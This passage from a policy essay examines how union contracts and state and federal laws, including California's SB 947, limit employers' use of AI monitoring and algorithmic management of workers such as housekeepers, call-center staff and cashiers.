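The hotels keep the right to choose and buy their software, which partly answers the usual objection about management's authority. They might still object that the front desk needs certain rooms ready for guests who arrive early, and that they can't guarantee this if housekeepers can ignore the program. An agreement could let the hotel set the order of those few rooms and leave the rest to the housekeeper. Such details are easier to settle hotel by hotel than in a national clause written before anyone has seen the software.

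Delay is a more serious problem here than at Politico, since 165 days is almost five and a half months. The union's best reply is to point to the Marriott app, which housekeepers said made them less efficient. A hotel that asks housekeepers first may lose a few months but avoid paying for software that slows them down. This reply is weaker when a tool turns out to be good, because the hotel gains little from waiting.

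It is unclear how well the agreements work in practice. The figures come from the union, and Aramayo says only that the housekeeping agreements are "hopefully" helping workers avoid injury. Comparing injury rates at hotels before and after such an agreement would be a good test. The record does establish that a notice right can lead to real limits if it comes with a duty to bargain and a union willing to use it. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute's *Lifting Up Worker Voice on Technology* counts more than 100 negotiations over about seven years.

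### Limits on call-center data in the United States and Germany

Call-center employers have a good argument that AI can make evaluation fairer. A supervisor might listen to five of the several hundred calls a worker takes in a month, and might pick the worst five if they dislike the worker. Software can score every call by the same rules. Unions reply that the same rules can produce the same mistake every time, for instance if the software gives low tone scores to workers who handle angry customers' complaints.

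Virginia Doellgast, a labor scholar at Cornell University, and Nell Geiser of the Communications Workers of America studied agreements that respond to this problem in the United States and Germany. Equitable Growth's *Research shows unions dampen support for right-wing populism* summarizes their findings. In the United States, the Communications Workers negotiated a contract under which the employer uses AI monitoring primarily for training. In Germany, a large telecommunications union won agreements that restrict managers' access to individual workers' performance data and provide for consultation before management buys new AI technology.

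If the software gives a worker low tone scores for a month, the American clause lets a manager see them and use them for coaching. The word "primarily" might also allow an occasional warning, and the union would then have to argue that discipline had become more than a secondary use. Under a German agreement that allowed managers to see only team averages, the manager could not single out the worker. But nobody could use the scores to help a struggling worker unless the worker chose to share them.

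German negotiators also start from a stronger position. German law requires an employer to get the works council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor employees' behavior or performance. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation committee decides. In the United States, the employer would be free to install the technology after an impasse.

Limits on who can see monitoring data are easier to enforce than limits on how it is used. A union can ask for a list of the managers whose accounts can open individual scores, and any unauthorized name shows a breach. It is harder to show that an employer no longer uses monitoring mainly for training, because the union would have to collect warnings and coaching records from across the call center, most of which the employer holds.

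## Protection for workers without a union contract

Hertel-Fernandez concludes that collective bargaining and public policy have to work together, because nearly nine in ten American workers have no union contract. In the survey, 38 percent of union members reported a provision. If that rate holds for everyone a union represents, provisions cover about 4 percent of all wage and salary workers. Even if 80 percent of represented workers were covered, the figure would be only 9 percent (our calculations).

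The survey partly supports the case for legislation. More than six in ten members reported no provision or didn't know of one, so even a union contract may leave a worker unprotected. But the survey did not compare contracts with laws, so it can't show that any particular law would work better. Lack of awareness may also make laws less effective. If 42 percent of union members don't know what their contract contains, workers without a steward to ask are unlikely to know their statutory rights much better.

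At a nonunion supermarket chain, the registers might time every scan, and software might rank each store's cashiers by speed. If a cashier came last for a month, partly because many customers in her lane pay by check, her manager could give her a written warning.

### Which of the six provisions the law already grants

No general federal law gives the cashier any of the six provisions. The Fair Credit Reporting Act comes closest. It lets workers see and dispute reports that an employer buys from outside agencies, such as background checks, but it doesn't cover records the chain makes itself. Federal labor law protects her if she and her coworkers protest the rankings together, even without a union. EPIC (2026), a privacy research group, argues that this law dates from a time when bosses did their surveillance by watching union votes through binoculars.

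New York and Delaware require employers to notify workers if they monitor phone calls, email or internet use, but these laws probably don't cover a timer in a cash register. Connecticut's notice law is broader, covering most electronic collection of information about what employees do on the employer's premises.

California's warehouse quota law, in force since 2022, would help the picker from the earlier example more than the cashier, because it covers large warehouses and not supermarkets. Employers must describe each quota to workers in writing and may not punish anyone for missing an undisclosed quota. A picker who believes a quota made them miss a break can ask for the last 90 days of their own work-speed data. New York, Minnesota, Washington and Oregon have similar warehouse laws.

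California's privacy law goes furthest. Since 2023, it has given employees of larger for-profit companies the same rights over their data that customers have. From 1 January 2027, businesses must also follow new rules under that law on technology that replaces human judgment in decisions such as assigning work, setting pay or firing. According to the Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group that opposes further legislation, employers must explain beforehand what the technology is for and how they will use its output. Workers can generally opt out, unless the employer lets them appeal to a person with the authority to change the decision.

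| Provision | Closest legal right | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Written notice of some kinds of monitoring, or of technology that replaces a human decision (from 2027) | Employees in New York, Connecticut and Delaware (monitoring); workers at larger companies in California (technology) |
| Explanation | Statement of purpose before technology replaces a human decision (from 2027) | Workers at larger companies in California |
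| Limits | Bans on AI surveillance in bathrooms and on AI that infers emotions | Workers in California |
| Access | Copy of personal data, or of work-speed data | Workers at larger companies in California; warehouse workers in several states |
| Correction | Correction of inaccurate personal data | Workers at larger companies in California |
| Dispute | Opt-out or human appeal when technology decides alone (from 2027) | Workers at larger companies in California |

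A worker at a larger company in California may therefore have some version of all six without a union, while a worker in most other states has none. But the Californian rights can be narrow. The cashier's data are accurate, so a right to correct them would not remove the warning. The 2027 rules also give her no notice, explanation or appeal if her manager understood the ranking, had the authority to ignore it and looked at other relevant information, because they then treat the decision as made by a human.

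The limits on data collection are also specific. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the two bans in the table on 30 September 2026, according to the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026), which sponsored them. The ban on inferring emotions might help someone like Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls at a large health care company. In *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026), Pillion says her hoarse voice makes her struggle with software that scores her empathy. An employer might answer that the software scores how a worker sounds rather than what the worker feels.

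### California's "No Robo Bosses" law

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first "No Robo Bosses" bill, SB 7, in October 2025. In his veto message, reproduced by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026), he objected to "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools". Senator Jerry McNerney's second version, SB 947, left out the duty to notify workers before using a tool, although notice is the provision that union members report most often.

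Newsom signed SB 947 on the same day as the other bills, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), applies to employers of every size, including state and local government. It would change the cashier's case in several ways:

- The chain could not rely solely on the software's ranking to discipline her.
- If it relied primarily on the ranking, a person would have to corroborate it. If that person could not, or found the ranking inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the chain could not use it.
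- The chain would have to tell her in writing that it had relied primarily on software and that a person had reviewed the result, and name someone she could contact.
- She could ask for a "meaningful, objective description" of the data the software used about her.

The reviewer may corroborate the ranking with the same data that produced it. A manager could confirm the warning by checking the register log and seeing that the scans were slow. The version before the Assembly committee in June required an independent investigation, which would have been more likely to find the customers paying by check. The enacted text lists online customer reviews as possible corroboration, so a complaint about a slow line might count. Still, an honest reviewer who knew about the lane would have to call the ranking misleading and drop it.

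The law guarantees a human review, but it does not give the cashier a right to dispute the decision.

Enforcement may be the law's weakest part. The chain owes her a notice only if it relied "primarily" on the software, and the law does not define that word. A manager who had also watched her work could say the ranking was secondary and send no notice, and she might never learn that software was involved. If a case reaches a court or the state's Labor Commissioner and someone shows that the chain used the software, the chain has to prove that it did not primarily rely on it or that it followed the rules. But the legislature removed workers' right to sue on their own. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), a bill tracker, shows that late amendments also allowed the Labor Commissioner to enforce the law instead of requiring it. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, which is small for a supermarket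 chain.

Other amendments narrowed who benefits and what they receive. The June version, which Uber and Lyft opposed, covered independent contractors and "deactivation", the removal of a driver from an app. The final law covers only employees, and they receive a description of the data instead of a copy of their last 12 months of data.

A union contract can waive the California law, but only in clear and unambiguous terms, and only if the contract also "provides protection from algorithmic management". The law doesn't specify how strong that protection must be, so a union might give up the statute's protections in exchange for a weak clause. If a contract doesn't mention the subject, the statute still applies. This is safer for workers than the disputed federal treatment of management-rights clauses, under which broad wording may take away a union's say over new tools. A union in California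 can start from the statute and bargain for something better.

No one yet knows whether the law will protect workers. To find out, researchers could survey workers in California and neighboring states before July 2027 and again a year later, comparing how often software-based discipline happens and how often someone reverses it.

### The case against more state rules

A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce told the Assembly committee that SB 947 would raise costs for employers and consumers, expose even the smallest firms to costly lawsuits and discourage the development of tools that can reduce bias. CalChamber (2026) also listed several other AI bills as costly proposals that it argued would worsen the state's affordability crisis. Associations of cities, counties and school administrators also objected to SB 947, since it covers them as employers.

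The argument about lawsuits was stronger against earlier versions of the law, which let workers sue. The argument about cost depends on how an employer uses software. A shop owner who decides personally whom to warn has almost nothing new to do. A chain that issues hundreds of warnings a month from a ranking would have to pay people to check them, and those checks are the purpose of the law. If the software is good, the checks should rarely change anything. The chain can reasonably call them a waste, though the law does let it keep the ranking.

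The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft, Workday and OpenAI, argues that one firing involving software could fall under California's civil rights rules, its privacy rules and SB 947, each with a different definition of the technology and of human involvement. The Alliance adds that the state's privacy agency considered covering software that was only a "key factor" in a human decision, and chose not to. SB 947 reverses much of that choice six months after companies have to start following the privacy rules, before anyone can see how well those rules work.

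This is the opponents' best argument, and the undefined word "primarily" strengthens it. The definitions could have been the same. But waiting also has a downside for workers, because the privacy rules leave out most decisions in which a competent manager follows a score. Supporters of SB 947 cited a 2025 ResumeBuilder survey in which 60 percent of managers used AI for critical decisions about workers, and a fifth of those managers let it decide without human input, which would be 12 percent of all managers. Even if the survey is accurate, a ban on relying solely on software affects only that group. The disputed rules on "primary" reliance could reach many of the others.

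### Federal bills and the push to override state laws

Congress has considered similar protections without enacting them. The No Robot Bosses Act, introduced in 2023, would stop employers from relying solely on software for employment decisions. A companion proposal, the Stop Spying Bosses Act, would ban surveillance meant to monitor workers' organizing, according to the Center for American Progress, a liberal research group that supports both. Supporters would have to reintroduce any version still pending when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

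The Trump administration wants to limit state regulation of AI. Roosevelt Institute's *A Call for Proactive, Worker-Powered AI Governance* (2026) describes an order that directs the attorney general to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. Bloomberg Law's *Labor Pushes AI Protections in Work Contracts* (2026) reports that the White House also asked Congress in the spring to overturn state AI regulations, and that union leaders objected.

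The administration can point to a real problem with inconsistent state laws. Legislators in more than 40 states introduced over 350 bills on AI and work in 2025. If a supermarket chain operates in 20 states and each defines automated decisions differently, the chain will spend more on lawyers while its cashiers may gain little. A single federal standard would solve this only if it replaced the state rules with its own protections. Overriding the state rules without replacing them would leave a cashier in California with about as much protection as one in a state that never passed a law.

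An executive order cannot repeal a state law. The attorney general would have to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute. If Congress passed an override, its effect would depend on the wording. One that applied to "AI laws" would threaten SB 947 but might not cover Connecticut's notice law, which predates the current technology and doesn't mention AI. An override would not normally affect union contracts, because a clause on tracking is a private agreement, not a state regulation. Contracts may become more important if the federal push succeeds.

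### Making it easier to win a contract

In late November 2026, the Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* argued that workers know best how AI affects their jobs and that unions let them win the protections they need. It mainly recommended strengthening bargaining through bills like the Protecting the Right to Organize (PRO) Act. The institute's earlier *A worker-centered approach to policy in the era of AI* suggested that Congress clarify workers' right to bargain about AI.

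The PRO Act would make it easier for the cashier and her coworkers to form a union and reach a contract, in which they could ask for a clause on rankings, but it would not regulate the supermarket's software. The bill would raise penalties for employers who break labor law, ban mandatory meetings where employers argue against unions, and send the two sides to arbitration if they fail to agree on a first contract in time. Unions wait an average of 431 days for a first contract, according to testimony reported in *AFL-CIO’s Calemine defends PRO Act vs GOP union-bashing* (Gruenberg, 2026), an article in a left-wing labor publication.

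Arbitration might not produce a clause on tracking. Arbitrators who set contract terms usually look at what comparable employers have agreed to, and only 22 percent of members of the main grocery union reported having such a clause. The cashiers might get a normal supermarket contract, with a grievance procedure but nothing about rankings. That would still help, because the union could challenge the written warning as unfair.

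The software could also make organizing harder. The Assembly committee's analysis mentions a product that uses employee surveys and personnel data to rate how vulnerable a workplace is to unionizing. SB 947 forbids employers to use software to "predict and take adverse action" against workers for exercising their rights, whereas the June version said "or" instead of "and". An employer that only predicts which stores might unionize, and sends more managers there, may therefore be within the law.

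Republicans mainly object that the PRO Act would tilt bargaining too far toward unions. Representative Virginia Foxx argued at a hearing on 3 December 2026 that unions "would win every strike", because the bill would stop employers from permanently replacing strikers. That is an exaggeration, since strikers would still lose pay. Employers have a better argument about arbitration, which could let an outsider with no experience running a supermarket write rules for its checkout system.

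The bill has a good chance of passing the next House, where Democrats will hold at least 259 of 435 seats and several of them have promised to bring it up quickly. It would probably still need 60 votes in the Senate and President Trump's signature. Overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House if every member voted.

Even if union representation rose to 30 percent of workers and 38 percent of represented workers had a provision, only about 11 percent of all workers would have one (our calculation). That would be almost three times the current share.

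### Setting rules for a whole industry

Sectoral bargaining could protect the cashier even if the cashier's own store is not unionized. The Economic Policy Institute's *Sectoral bargaining FAQ* explains that one or more unions negotiate with several employers, and the resulting agreement binds every workplace in an industry or region. A retail union might agree with the largest chains that no store may discipline cashiers for scan speed alone, and that rule would also apply at this cashier's store.

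The Center for American Progress' *Sectoral Bargaining Is Key to Protecting Workers During AI Transition*, published in October 2026, argues that high union membership is sometimes not enough to protect workers through technological change. One possible reason is competition. If a unionized chain gives its cashiers time to handle checks and coupons while a rival pushes its own to scan faster, the rival may have lower prices. A rule that binds both chains removes that advantage.

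American labor law has never had a general system of this kind, and it prevents states from creating one for most private employers. In November 2026, the Roosevelt Institute's *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy* proposed that Congress lift this barrier for bargaining with multiple employers over AI and related technologies. Limiting the change to technology may make it easier to pass, but unions usually win technology clauses as part of a larger deal. A union that could bargain only over software would have no wage demand to give up in exchange for a ban on rankings.

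The same proposal also considers industry standards boards. *Raising Middle-Class Pay and Working Conditions through Sectoral Standards*, from PERI, an economics institute at the University of Massachusetts, describes these as public, representative bodies that would set binding pay floors and oversee the use of technology. The cashier could describe the rankings at a hearing, and the board could order every supermarket in the state to adjust scan times for payment by check. States already have wide power to set minimum standards. California has a council for fast food, and Minnesota has a board for nursing homes. A state board therefore needs less help from Congress, although a federal override of state AI laws might cancel its rules on software.

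Employers can object that under both systems, one rule will not fit every store. A village grocer with two registers would have to follow the same standard as a chain with 2,000, and a small firm might have had no part in writing it. Software also changes more often than boards meet. The hotel workers' union handled this by bargaining over each new tool as it arrived, but a body responsible for an entire industry could not easily do the same.

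Enforcement would be harder too. In a unionized supermarket, a steward who sees that the warning breaks the contract can file a grievance within days. The nonunion cashier would have to learn that the industry rule exists, and then probably complain to a state agency while still working for the manager who warned her. An industry agreement could give the union the right to visit nonunion stores and bring complaints on workers' behalf. Without that right, enforcement would depend heavily on inspectors.
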